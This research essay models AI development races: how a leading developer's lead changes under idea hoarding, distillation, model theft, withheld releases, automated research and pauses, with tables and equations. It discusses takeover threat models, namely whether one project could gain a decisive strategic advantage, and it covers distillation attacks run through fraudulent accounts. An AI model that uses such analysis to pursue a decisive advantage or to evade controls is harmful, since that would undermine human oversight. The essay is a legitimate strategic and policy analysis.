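*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world even if progress were gradual, meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The usual objection was that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project makes innovations at its own rate, publishes or hoards them, and can use all public innovations plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if its rivals together produce far more, and its advantage grows as long as it adds to its hoard fastest.

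He then argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, so if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions. A leader could therefore plausibly keep its lead for the few years it needed. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that some project could gain a decisive advantage.

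Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains a mistake he found in this argument. He had treated a lead in hoarded ideas as if it were a lead in time. If every project hoards everything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays fixed. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they reach the motorway still three seconds apart.

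Suppose the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. Most of the acceleration then helps both developers equally. The leader's progress pulls slightly further ahead of the follower's, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

To formalise this, let p be the growth that shared progress gives both developers, and let h_L and h_F be the growth that the leader and the follower add in-house. With G for the log gap,

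leader's growth rate = h_L + p

follower's growth rate = h_F + p

dG/dt = h_L − h_F

Shared progress leaves the log gap between leader and follower unchanged, but faster shared progress shortens the calendar lag. At a steady pace, that lag is the log gap divided by the leader's growth rate. A log gap of 0.3 means the leader is 1.35 times as capable as the follower. This is a lag of three months if the leader's log capability grows by 0.1 a month, and nine days if it grows by 1.0 a month. To be three months ahead at the faster pace, the leader would need a log gap of 3, which means being 20 times as capable as the follower.

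Whether the leader can build up such an advantage depends on how much of its progress the follower can neither obtain nor match. The table assumes that the pace rises smoothly from 0.1 to 1.0 a month over three years and that the leader starts three months ahead.

| Share of the leader's progress that the follower lacks | Log lead after three years | Capability ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
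| None | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.3 months |
| 10 percent | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 months |
| 30 percent | 4.5 | 92 | 5.3 months |

In Kokotajlo's example, the follower lacks the full 10 percent that the leader hoards only if the follower discovers nothing itself. If its research is as good as the leader's, it lacks nothing and the lag falls to nine days. The leader must hoard about 17 percent to stay three months ahead. If the same acceleration takes one year instead of three, it must hoard 42 percent because it has less time to build up its lead in knowledge.

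Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. The table partly supports this, provided no rival does nearly as much. If a rival did 20 percent, the difference would be only 10 percentage points and the lag would shrink.

One reader asked whether the power to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, a log lead of 0.3 gives the same advantage at any pace, and acceleration alone neither helps nor hurts the leader. But the original argument relied on acceleration to turn an ordinary lead of a year or so into the equivalent of decades. Another reader pointed out that hoarding ideas gets easier if research speeds up and spying does not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would favour the leader,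 but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lag.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that efficiency gains shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Over the same period, the training compute of the best-scoring model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shared efficiency gains made up about a fifth of the combined gain from efficiency and compute.

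The other four fifths is not necessarily private. Both developers can buy more chips, and this shared growth in compute shortens the lag just as shared ideas do. The factor of 7.5 is also an average improvement over time, so it would include a technique that every company discovered separately and kept secret. The estimate suggests that published ideas contributed less to progress than in Kokotajlo's example, but it cannot show how much of a leader's progress a follower would have lacked.

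### When only the leader automates its research

A developer that gets most of its progress from others also gains less from automating its own research. Hjalmar Wijk made this point in a forum comment about an estimate that automation would speed up algorithmic progress 15 times. He imagined a company that produces 30 percent of its own algorithmic progress and takes the rest from other companies, academia and open-source projects. If this company alone automates, the multiplier applies only to the 30 percent:

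speed-up = 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 = 5.2

With 10 percent produced in-house, the speed-up would be only 2.4.

But a smaller speed-up can still produce as large a lead. Suppose the leader and follower both start at a pace of 0.1 a month, with 0.03 from their own research and 0.07 from shared progress, and the leader is three months ahead. After the leader automates, its pace rises to 0.52 while the follower's stays at 0.1. The leader's own research now accounts for 87 percent of its progress. If it hoards that research, the gap in log capability widens by 0.42 a month, and after six months the leader is 17 times as capable as the follower.

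If the follower also automates, both run at 0.52, the log gap stays at 0.3 and the lag falls to about 17 days. If academia and everyone else automate too, the pace reaches 1.5 and the lag falls to six days. So Kokotajlo's wind helps the follower keep up far more when automation spreads quickly than when only the leader has it.

Wijk doubted that the leader would be the only developer with automation for long unless it was already producing most of its own progress. Otherwise, he expected other groups to be close behind and to automate at about the same time. A respondent agreed that frontier companies produce most algorithmic progress, but was unsure how much the leader gains from those slightly behind it. The respondent added that a leader might make up for lost outside progress by acquiring its rivals' chips.

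### Spillover from released models

A company that learns from a rival's product can learn only from what the rival deploys. With D for the capability of the leader's best deployed model, the follower's equation becomes

dA_F/dt = own research + δ max(D − A_F, 0)

This is Gan's diffusion term with D in place of A_L. In the worked example, the leader advances one unit a month and the follower settles six units behind D. If the leader withholds every model for three months, D is three units below the leader's true capability, and the follower is nine months behind the leader instead of six.

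Withholding models helps the leader even more during a pause. Suppose the leader halts research but keeps releasing finished models on schedule. The follower keeps pace for three more months and then needs twelve to close the gap, so it catches up after fifteen months. If the leader also stops releasing models, the follower reaches the public level after twelve months but is still three units behind the leader. Its own research, at 0.2 units a month, takes another fifteen months to cover that distance, so it catches up after 27 months. These figures assume that knowledge passes only through released models, but a researcher who changes employers also knows about unreleased ones.

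Leaders sometimes withhold models from general release. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, several models went only to selected organisations in the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. Withholding a model reduces sales, but it also means rivals take longer to see how far the leader has got. Kokotajlo expected AI companies to accept the lost sales, because investors and parent companies had already supported some of them for years without profit.

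Distillation has a further limit. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a company that buys n tokens of output from an established rival and trains on them. The quality of the copy is

q = q_max − k/n^t

where k measures how much the copy still lacks after the smallest purchase, and t, between zero and one, is the learning rate. The ceiling q_max is below the quality of the rival's deployed model, since the copy has no other source of knowledge. If the deployed model scores 100, the ceiling is 90, k is 40 and t is one half, then the smallest purchase gives a copy that scores 50. Four times as many tokens give 70, and sixteen times as many give 80. Each quadrupling halves what is left. The proportional rule would wrongly let the copy approach 100.

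How much the competitor distils also depends on the leader's price. In a version where users' concern for quality is spread evenly from low to high, Sen and colleagues find that when the leader's price is low, raising it leads the competitor to distil more. Above some threshold, raising the price further leads the competitor to distil less, because it can win customers with a cheap model of modest quality. The leader's business decisions therefore partly determine the diffusion rate, which most race models treat as a constant.

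Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. These figures come from Anthropic, which wants to stop such distillation, and they don't measure gains in capability. If returns diminish as Sen and colleagues assume, with t at one half, nine times as many exchanges would cut a copy's remaining shortfall only to a third of its size. Anthropic also says that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

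All the campaigns described in September targeted models on general release. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the public cannot use. This fits an equation that includes D, but it is a weak test because few outsiders could have queried those models.

### Building the next model with the leader's last one

Whitfill questioned a common claim, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei among others, that AI systems improving their successors could lock in the present leader's advantage. In his example, a follower uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build GPT-9. The follower can then use the released model to do research as well as train on its outputs, so it is no longer limited to matching that model.

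In the equations, the follower's research feedback now comes from D whenever D is higher than its own capability:

dA_F/dt = f(max(A_F, D))

In the accelerating race from earlier, f(A) is A²/60 and both developers have the same compute. In month 54 the leader is at 10 and the follower at 5. The table shows where the follower is three months later, when the leader reaches 20.

| Best model available for the follower's research | Follower's capability | Capability ratio | Calendar lag |
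|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 months |
| A leader's model with 70 percent of the internal capability | 9.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 months |
| The leader's best | 15 | 1.3 | 1.0 month |

A follower with access to the leader's best model cuts its lag from six months to one in a single quarter, without copying any discovery. Whitfill is therefore right that research feedback does not necessarily entrench the leader.

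But the follower in the table never overtakes the leader. With the same model and compute, it advances exactly as fast as the leader, but from a lower starting point. Whitfill's follower takes the lead by building GPT-9 first, but OpenAI had GPT-8 first and could have started on GPT-9 sooner. To pass OpenAI, the follower would need another advantage, perhaps extra chips bought with the money it saved on GPT-7 and GPT-8.

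Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for developers with little compute. Copying a frontier company's innovations and training on its models' outputs make such a developer more efficient, but mainly help it catch up. It has a chance to overtake the frontier companies only if it finds better algorithms and improves data faster than they do. Whitfill's follower falls between these two cases because it uses the leader's model to find better algorithms.

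Whitfill asked whether anyone had shown that OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. A leader that withheld its best model, as the replies proposed, could still sell weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or only what its AI produces. Rationing computation could also work, because a customer running thousands of AI researchers needs far more of it than most. OpenAI already hides its reasoning models' full chains of thought, the working they write out before answering, so that competitors cannot train on them.

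The middle row of the table suggests that selling a weaker model than the one it uses internally only partly protects a leader's advantage. A leader that sells a model with 70 percent of its internal capability still loses almost half of its six-month lead in three months. To keep the full lead, it would have to release nothing better than the follower already has, and so give up sales of its best work.

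### Theft as a random event

Withholding a model does not protect it from theft, and a stolen copy carries the leader's internal capability, not the deployed one. Theft also happens at a particular moment. A simple model gives it a constant rate μ, so that the chance of a theft in a short time dt is μ dt, and assumes that each theft closes the whole gap. Between thefts the gap G widens at ν − a, the leader's speed minus the follower's own. In the time dt, the average gap therefore gains (ν − a) dt and loses μ dt times its present size:

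d(average G)/dt = ν − a − μ × (average G)

Proportional diffusion follows the same equation with δ in place of μ. If a theft closes only half the gap, δ corresponds to μ/2.

Economists already model knowledge as passing in one-off jumps. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates model an economy in which two firms compete in each of many product markets. At random times, with an average rate δ, a follower replicates the frontier technology and draws level at once. They call δ "knowledge diffusion". Some followers are always drawing level because there are so many markets, so the average describes the economy well. It can describe a two-developer AI race very badly, because the race is a single market.

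In the worked example, a theft rate of 13.3 percent a month means one theft every 7.5 months on average. The average gap settles at six units, as it does under smooth diffusion. But the gap in any one race depends on how long ago the last theft was. At a randomly chosen moment, the follower has a 15 percent chance of being less than one unit behind and a 14 percent chance of being more than twelve units behind.

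The difference is largest in a short takeoff. Suppose thefts happen once a year on average, the follower starts six units behind, and the two developers otherwise advance at the same speed. Smooth diffusion at the equivalent rate would leave a gap of 3.6 units after six months. With theft, the chance that none occurs in six months is

e^(−0.5) = 61 percent

so the gap is still six units with a probability of 61 percent and zero with a probability of 39 percent. It averages 3.6, but no race ends there. If the same progress took five years, the chance of no theft would be under 1 percent. Kokotajlo's claim that leaks will not speed up with research matters most here, because a fast enough takeoff could finish before the first theft.

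Research feedback makes the average still more misleading. With smooth diffusion, the log gap grows without limit if r, the strength of the feedback, exceeds δ. Suppose r is 0.3 a year and diffusion is replaced by thefts at a rate of 0.2 a year, each of which cuts the log gap to some small residue. After 20 years the average gap is 20 times the residue and still growing, as the smooth equation would suggest. Yet the median gap is only 2.8 times the residue and has stopped growing. Just under 2 percent of races have had no theft by then, and they account for more than a third of the average. *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting* (2021) studies the same kind of process with random noise in the growth, and finds that an average over a limited number of histories can behave quite differently from the average over all of them. A forecaster who used the smooth equation would predict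 an ever-growing lead, even though the follower typically draws close every few years.

### Several channels, and what follows a theft

Theft is only one of the sudden ways to lose a lead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time until an outsider has an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The outsider might steal the model, receive a leak, distil a hosted version, buy access through an intermediary, develop its own or wait for a rival's release. If each route has a constant rate and they are independent, the rates add up to a total λ, and the chance of having a substitute by time t is

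1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose theft has a rate of 0.5 a year, leaks 0.3 and rival releases 0.2. The chance that at least one happens within six months is 39 percent. If better security halves the theft rate, the chance falls only to 31 percent, because the rates of leaks and rival releases stay the same. Commey assumes rather than measures baseline rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The calculation also treats the three events as independent, which is doubtful because a single breach could expose both a model and the methods behind it.

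A follower may need time to put a stolen model to use. If it needs a month, its chance of catching up within six months, at a rate of one theft a year, drops from 39 to 34 percent. The delay can be much longer when the follower has to build something. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make its first bomb.

How a model should represent theft also depends on what is stolen. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, separates the security of model weights from that of algorithmic secrets, the recent insights that make training more efficient. Secrets are harder to protect because they take up little space and many employees know them. They probably leak often and in small pieces, which suits a smooth diffusion term. A jump is a better fit for stolen weights, because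 they give the follower the leader's capability all at once. After that, the follower has to improve on the model with its own chips and staff.

The assumption of a constant theft rate is hard to justify after the first theft, because the leader may tighten security. In Dean's scenario, China is about six months behind until it steals the leading American model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps to tighten security, although full protection against a top-priority state operation takes about a year. If security became perfect after one theft, the gap in the worked example would reset to zero and then grow by 0.8 units a month without levelling off.

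The follower's incentive to steal also changes with the gap. In Commey's model, an outsider puts more effort into acquiring a substitute when access is worth more to it. A follower that has just drawn level has little to gain from another theft, but it has more to gain as the leader pulls ahead again. The theft rate would then rise with the gap, as catch-up does in Sytsma's footnote, and the leader's largest leads would be the most likely to end suddenly.

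## The same race under each form of spillover

Benhabib and Spiegel saw no prior reason to prefer either of their two spillover rules, but one always keeps the follower in the race and the other can let it fall behind for good. To compare the effects of four rules, we give them the same starting point and then change the leader's pace.

Suppose the leader grows at a continuous rate of 10 percent a month and the follower is six months behind, so the leader is 1.82 times as capable. The follower's own research makes it grow at 5 percent a month, except under the fixed delay, where it only copies the leader. Each spillover rule then has one constant left to set, and only one value of that constant keeps the follower exactly six months behind. All of these numbers are illustrative.

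| Rule | Follower's growth rate | Constant that fits the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | The leader's growth rate τ months ago | τ = 6 months |
| Gap in levels | 0.05 + δ(A_L/A_F − 1) | δ = 0.061 |
| Gap in logarithms | 0.05 + δ ln(A_L/A_F) | δ = 0.083 |
| Logistic | 0.05 + s(1 − A_F/A_L) | s = 0.111 |

As long as the leader keeps growing at 10 percent, the four rules describe exactly the same race.

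### When the leader speeds up

If automated research raises the leader's growth to 15 or 50 percent a month, while the follower's own growth and the constants in the table stay the same, the race settles in these positions.

| Rule | Ratio at 15 percent | Lag at 15 percent | Ratio at 50 percent | Lag at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 2.5 | 6.0 months | 20 | 6.0 months |
| Gap in levels | 2.6 | 6.5 months | 8.4 | 4.3 months |
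| Gap in logarithms | 3.3 | 8.0 months | 221 | 10.8 months |
| Logistic | 10 | 15.5 months | Grows without limit | Grows by 0.7 months every month |

At 50 percent, the lag shrinks under one rule, stays the same under another, nearly doubles under a third and keeps growing under the last. A modeller using the same starting data could therefore report either that automation erodes the leader's head start or that it makes the head start permanent, depending on the spillover rule.

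With a fixed delay, the follower is still six months behind, but the leader now multiplies its capability by 20 in six months instead of by 1.82.

Under the other rules, the size of the gap depends on how much growth the spillover has to supply. At the start it supplied 5 percentage points a month. For the follower to keep pace with a leader growing at 50 percent a month, it has to supply 45, nine times as much. When the gap is measured in levels, spillover is proportional to the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, minus one, so that quantity has to rise ninefold, from 0.82 to 7.4. The leader is then 8.4 times as capable as the follower, but at its new growth rate this is a lead of only 4.3 months.

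When the gap is measured in logarithms, it has to rise ninefold, which raises the capability ratio to its ninth power, from 1.82 to 221. The leader moves only five times as fast as before, so covering the larger gap takes 1.8 times as long, and the lag grows from 6 months to 10.8.

The logistic rule caps the spillover at 11 percentage points, so the follower keeps falling further behind any leader that grows faster than about 16 percent a month. Benhabib and Spiegel write in their 2002 draft that the ratio of leader to follower stays constant when the leader grows at exactly the follower's maximum rate. This is a mistake, because their equation makes the ratio rise steadily in that case, here by 0.11 a month.

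Whether the lag lengthens or shortens can depend on how much the leader accelerates. When spillover depends on the gap in levels, the lag rises from six months to 6.5 if the leader's growth increases by half, to 15 percent, because spillover has to double for the follower to keep pace. The lag returns to six months when the leader's growth reaches about 23 percent, and it keeps falling as growth increases further.

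### The first two years

The developers take time to reach their settled positions. This table shows the capability ratio, with the calendar lag in months in brackets, after the leader's growth rate jumps overnight from 10 to 50 percent.

| Months after the jump | Fixed delay | Gap in levels | Gap in logarithms | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 (6.0) | 1.8 (6.0) | 1.8 (6.0) | 1.8 (6.0) |
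| 3 | 6.0 (6.0) | 4.7 (3.5) | 5.3 (4.6) | 5.6 (5.3) |
| 6 | 20 (6.0) | 7.2 (3.9) | 12 (5.0) | 16 (5.6) |
| 12 | 20 (6.0) | 8.3 (4.2) | 38 (7.3) | 126 (9.7) |
| 24 | 20 (6.0) | 8.4 (4.3) | 116 (9.5) | 7,370 (17.8) |

For the first six months, the pure copier does worst, because the other three rules increase the spillover as soon as the gap widens. After a year, the copier is ahead of the followers under the logarithmic and logistic rules, and stays ahead.

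The lag is again misleading just after the change of pace. It falls at first even under the logistic rule, under which the leader is leaving the follower behind for good. The ratio would be a better early sign of this, since it triples under that rule in the first three months. But it would not help to tell the rules apart that early, because the ratios differ by less than a third at three months, compared with a factor of almost 900 at two years.

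### When the leader halts

The rules give much more similar results if the leader halts at the start instead of accelerating. The follower catches up after 8.6 months when spillover depends on the gap in levels, 8.3 months when it depends on the gap in logarithms, and 8.0 months under the logistic rule. The pure copier needs only 6.0 months because its spillover doesn't weaken as it gets closer to the leader.

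The three gap rules give similar results because each starts by adding 5 points of growth, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's only has to fall from 1.82 to 1, a range too short for the rules to differ much. When the follower has 80 percent of the leader's capability, spillover still adds 1.5 points a month with the gap in levels, 1.9 with the gap in logarithms and 2.2 under the logistic rule.

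How far the follower depends on the leader matters much more. If the follower's own research produced growth of 2 percent a month instead of 5, and we refitted the constants to the same six-month lag, catching up would take 13.1, 12.1 and 11.2 months under the three forms, close to the 12 months in Gan's calibration. We could therefore learn a good deal from a halt about the follower's dependence, but almost nothing about the form of the spillover.

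The agreement disappears if the halt comes after a period of fast growth.

| Rule | Catch-up time if the leader halts at the start | If it halts after a year at 50 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| Gap in levels | 8.6 months | 16 months |
| Gap in logarithms | 8.3 months | 23 months |
| Logistic | 8.0 months | 37 months |

After a year of fast growth, the gap is far wider than the one we fitted the rules to, and each rule extrapolates differently. The order of the gap rules is the same as during the acceleration. Under the logistic rule, the follower catches up soonest from a narrow gap and latest from a wide one, because a distant leader helps it very little.

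A government therefore needs to know which spillover rule holds if it plans to let its companies race first and pause later, but not if it pauses now. The long catch-up times also depend on the follower's own growth staying at 5 percent, and a follower that had automated its research would grow faster.

### When the follower automates too

Suppose AI speeds up the follower's own research as much as the leader's, so that the follower's own growth rises from 5 to 25 percent a month and the leader's from 10 to 50. The constants of the spillover rules stay the same. The next table compares this case with the earlier one and with a third in which AI also makes the spillover five times as fast. It gives the settled lag, with the capability ratio in brackets.

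| Rule | Only the leader speeds up | Follower's own research speeds up too | Spillover speeds up as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 6.0 months (20) | 6.0 months (20) | 1.2 months (1.8) |
| Gap in levels | 4.3 months (8.4) | 3.3 months (5.1) | 1.2 months (1.8) |
| Gap in logarithms | 10.8 months (221) | 6.0 months (20) | 1.2 months (1.8) |
| Logistic | Grows by 0.7 months a month | Grows by 0.3 months a month | 1.2 months (1.8) |

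When the gap is measured in logarithms, the lag returns to exactly six months. The spillover must now supply 25 points of growth, five times as many as at the start, so the log gap is five times as wide. The leader is also growing five times as fast, so it covers that gap in the same time. This is the same lag as under the fixed delay, although here the follower produces half of its growth itself.

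Under logistic spillover, the follower still falls further and further behind the leader, but more slowly. Its own research and the spillover together give it at most 36 percent growth. To keep up, it would need 39 percent growth from its own research, nearly eight times the original rate, while the leader's growth has risen only fivefold.

In the last column the four rules agree again, because everything happens five times as fast and nothing else has changed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes such a uniform speed-up for a single developer, in which AI could deliver ten years of human-paced progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. The rules disagree only when something does not speed up. In the first column, the follower's research and the spillover both stay at their original speed, and in the second, only the spillover does.

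The argument about automation and the lead is thus partly about which activities remain unautomated. The second column is the better guide if copying depends mainly on people changing jobs, but the last column is closer to the truth if AI systems can do most of the copying.

### A leader whose growth keeps rising

With strong research feedback, the leader's growth rate would go on rising, as in the accelerating race from earlier. That race is the case β = 1 of a more general equation:

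dA_L/dt = kA_L^(1+β)

For any β above zero, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date t*, and its growth rate at any earlier date t is 1/(β(t* − t)).

Take β between zero and one, and let the follower's own growth stay at 5 percent. With the gap in levels, almost all of the follower's progress near the end comes from spillover, and the capability ratio approaches

A_L/A_F ≈ (1 − β)g/δ

where g is the leader's current growth rate. Since g goes to infinity, so does the ratio. The calendar lag follows from the leader's path:

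lag = (t* − t)((A_L/A_F)^β − 1)

As the time left, t* − t, shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows in proportion to one over the time left. The formula raises the ratio to the power β, which is below one, so this term grows more slowly than the time left shrinks. The lag in months therefore goes to zero, even as the leader becomes infinitely more capable than the follower.

When spillover depends on the gap in logarithms, the ratio also goes to infinity, but a positive lag remains. The logarithm of the leader's capability rises so slowly, even near t*, that the follower's total gain from it is finite. The follower's capability is therefore finite at t*, and the leader passed that level some time earlier.

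For example, let β be one half. The leader grows at a steady 10 percent until month 0. Its growth rate then climbs, and the formula reaches infinity in month 20. The spillover constants are the same as before.

| Month | Leader's growth per month | Ratio, gap in levels | Lag, gap in levels | Ratio, gap in logs | Lag, gap in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 1.8 | 6.0 months | 1.8 | 6.0 months |
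| 10 | 20 percent | 2.4 | 5.5 months | 2.5 | 5.7 months |
| 15 | 40 percent | 4.0 | 5.1 months | 4.7 | 5.9 months |
| 18 | 100 percent | 9.1 | 4.0 months | 15 | 5.8 months |
| 19 | 200 percent | 17 | 3.2 months | 45 | 5.7 months |
| 19.9 | 2,000 percent | 166 | 1.2 months | 2,920 | 5.3 months |

When the gap is measured in logarithms, the lag ends at 5.2 months. By then the follower is about 15 times as capable as the leader was in month 0. The lag never gets near the 10.8 months of the earlier example, because the leader doesn't keep any one pace long enough for the gap to settle. Under the logistic rule, the lag ends at 7.9 months.

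In the limit, the two lags are zero and five months, but most of that difference arises in the final few weeks. In month 15, when the leader is already growing four times as fast as at the start, the lags are less than a month apart. The last row is also absurd as a forecast. The leader's capability doubles about once a day, and when spillover depends on the gap in levels, the follower's doubles every two days, almost entirely through copying. The lag goes to zero only if engineers, or their AI systems, can absorb a rival's discoveries that fast. Any minimum time for copying would keep the lag above zero.

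The leader would hit limits of its own first. Ord stresses the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero fast enough, which Ord considers very unlikely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but better pretraining takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes a fast exponential if each round still multiplies capability by about the same factor. Later, capability levels off as the developer reaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or training data.

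On that path, the leader first grows exponentially at a human pace, then its growth rate rises until it is growing exponentially at a machine pace, and finally it levels off. The machine-paced phase resembles the example at 50 percent, and if it lasts, the gap approaches the settled positions given there. The plateau has the same effect as a halt, so even the logistic follower eventually catches up if it can reach the same plateau. But the leader may have years before then to use its advantage.

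The two rules still give different results when growth doesn't reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that such growth can be faster than any exponential, for instance when dA/dt is proportional to A ln A. The growth rate then rises exponentially. If it rises by 10 percent a month, the lag settles at 7.9 months when spillover depends on the gap in logarithms. When spillover depends on the gap in levels, the lag still shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

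### Which measure for which question

Catch-up time is the relevant measure for a government deciding whether its companies can pause without losing their lead, because the calendar lag can greatly understate how long a pause could last. After a year at 50 percent growth, the lag is 4.2 months with the gap in levels, 7.3 with the gap in logarithms and 9.7 under the logistic rule, but the leader could halt for three to four times as long before the follower drew level. The AI Futures Project relied on the same distinction when it argued that the United States had time to pause on its own.

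A treaty needs a stricter measure, because if both sides pause and one secretly resumes, the other has only the catch-up time to detect the breach and restart. Gan calls this the response window, and it shrinks as chips arrive during the pause. In the calibrated model, inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would be in time if it began on the first day of the pause, when catching up takes twelve months. If it began a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

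Gan also works out when the window becomes too short for an agreement to hold. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. With Gan's invented payoffs, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause, or after 15 months if restarting takes a month. Different payoffs would change the exact dates, but the capability gap stays the same throughout, so an inspector could not find the problem by watching it.

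If the worry is that a rival will acquire a dangerous capability the leader already has, the relevant measure is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. This time equals the calendar lag if the leader keeps a steady pace, but differs from it if the leader's pace changes. In the illustration, the follower takes six months if the leader continues to grow at 10 percent. If the leader halts, the follower takes 8.0 to 8.6 months under the three gap rules. If the leader jumps to 50 percent growth, the follower takes 3.2 months with the gap in levels, 3.8 with the gap in logarithms and 4.6 under the logistic rule. These times are shorter because the follower learns faster from a leader that is further ahead. A leader that speeds up can therefore widen its lead and still shorten the time its rival needs to reach the leader's present level.

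When the prize depends on relative strength at a given moment, the natural measure of the lead is the capability ratio or its logarithm. Sytsma's model shows how a technology ratio could translate into an income ratio. If two blocs use AI equally widely, face the same cost of capital and can invest without delay, a bloc with technology 20 times as good has 20 times the income per head. If capital adjusts slowly and earns a third of income, the immediate income lead is only about sevenfold. If capability translated into technology one for one, the ratio of 221 in the illustration would give an immediate income lead of about 37-fold, rising well past 100-fold as investment catches up. A leader at 50 percent growth would therefore cross Sytsma's 100-fold threshold for an extreme lead if spillover depends on the gap in logarithms, but not if it depends on the gap in levels.

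However, the ratio is only as meaningful as the scale used to calculate it. Ord notes that progress in computer chess looks linear in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of winning, because an Elo rating is a logarithm of those odds. Ord's other example is the average time between failures, which would go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes.

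Suppose the leader's AI fails once in 10,000 tasks and the follower's once in 100. Measured by failure rate, the leader is 100 times as capable, but the success rates are 99.99 percent and 99 percent, so a customer with a single task would hardly notice the difference. On a job that requires 1,000 steps in a row without an error, the leader's system would succeed about nine times in ten and the follower's about once in 23,000 attempts.

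## What data can say about the spillover term

All four rules in the illustration fitted a follower six months behind, and their forecasts differed only once the leader changed pace. In real data too, a constant lag behind a leader moving at a steady pace could result from a fixed copying delay, diffusion in proportion to either kind of gap, or logistic diffusion that has not reached its ceiling. It could also result from the follower starting later and learning nothing from the leader.

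Under the rule in logarithms, the lag is (1 − a/g)/δ, where δ is the diffusion rate and a/g is the share of the follower's growth that comes from its own research. A lag of three months gives one equation for two unknowns, which economists call an identification problem. δ is 33 percent a month if the share is zero, 17 percent if it is half, and 3 percent if it is nine tenths. Another ten years of data at the same pace would make the estimate of the lag more precise but would not improve the estimate of δ.

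A halt or change of pace by the leader adds a second equation. No leading developer has halted long enough to help, so the evidence has to come from changes of pace.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most published lags compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general measure of capability, to the release of the open model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December, but by then it was not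 the best open model.

On 3 December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The model was the same, but 29 days had passed without a better open one. The lag of the best open model rises by a day every day and drops when a better one comes out. If a new open leader came out every three months, each two months behind on arrival, the lag would average three and a half months. The race models have smooth curves, so anyone who fits them to these data must choose whether to match the low points or the average.

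Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It first published an average lag in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeats the measurement for models released since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier frontier closed models on a cybersecurity version of the index.

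In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own cyber test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

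| Measurement | Subject | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, November 2026, at release | General | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
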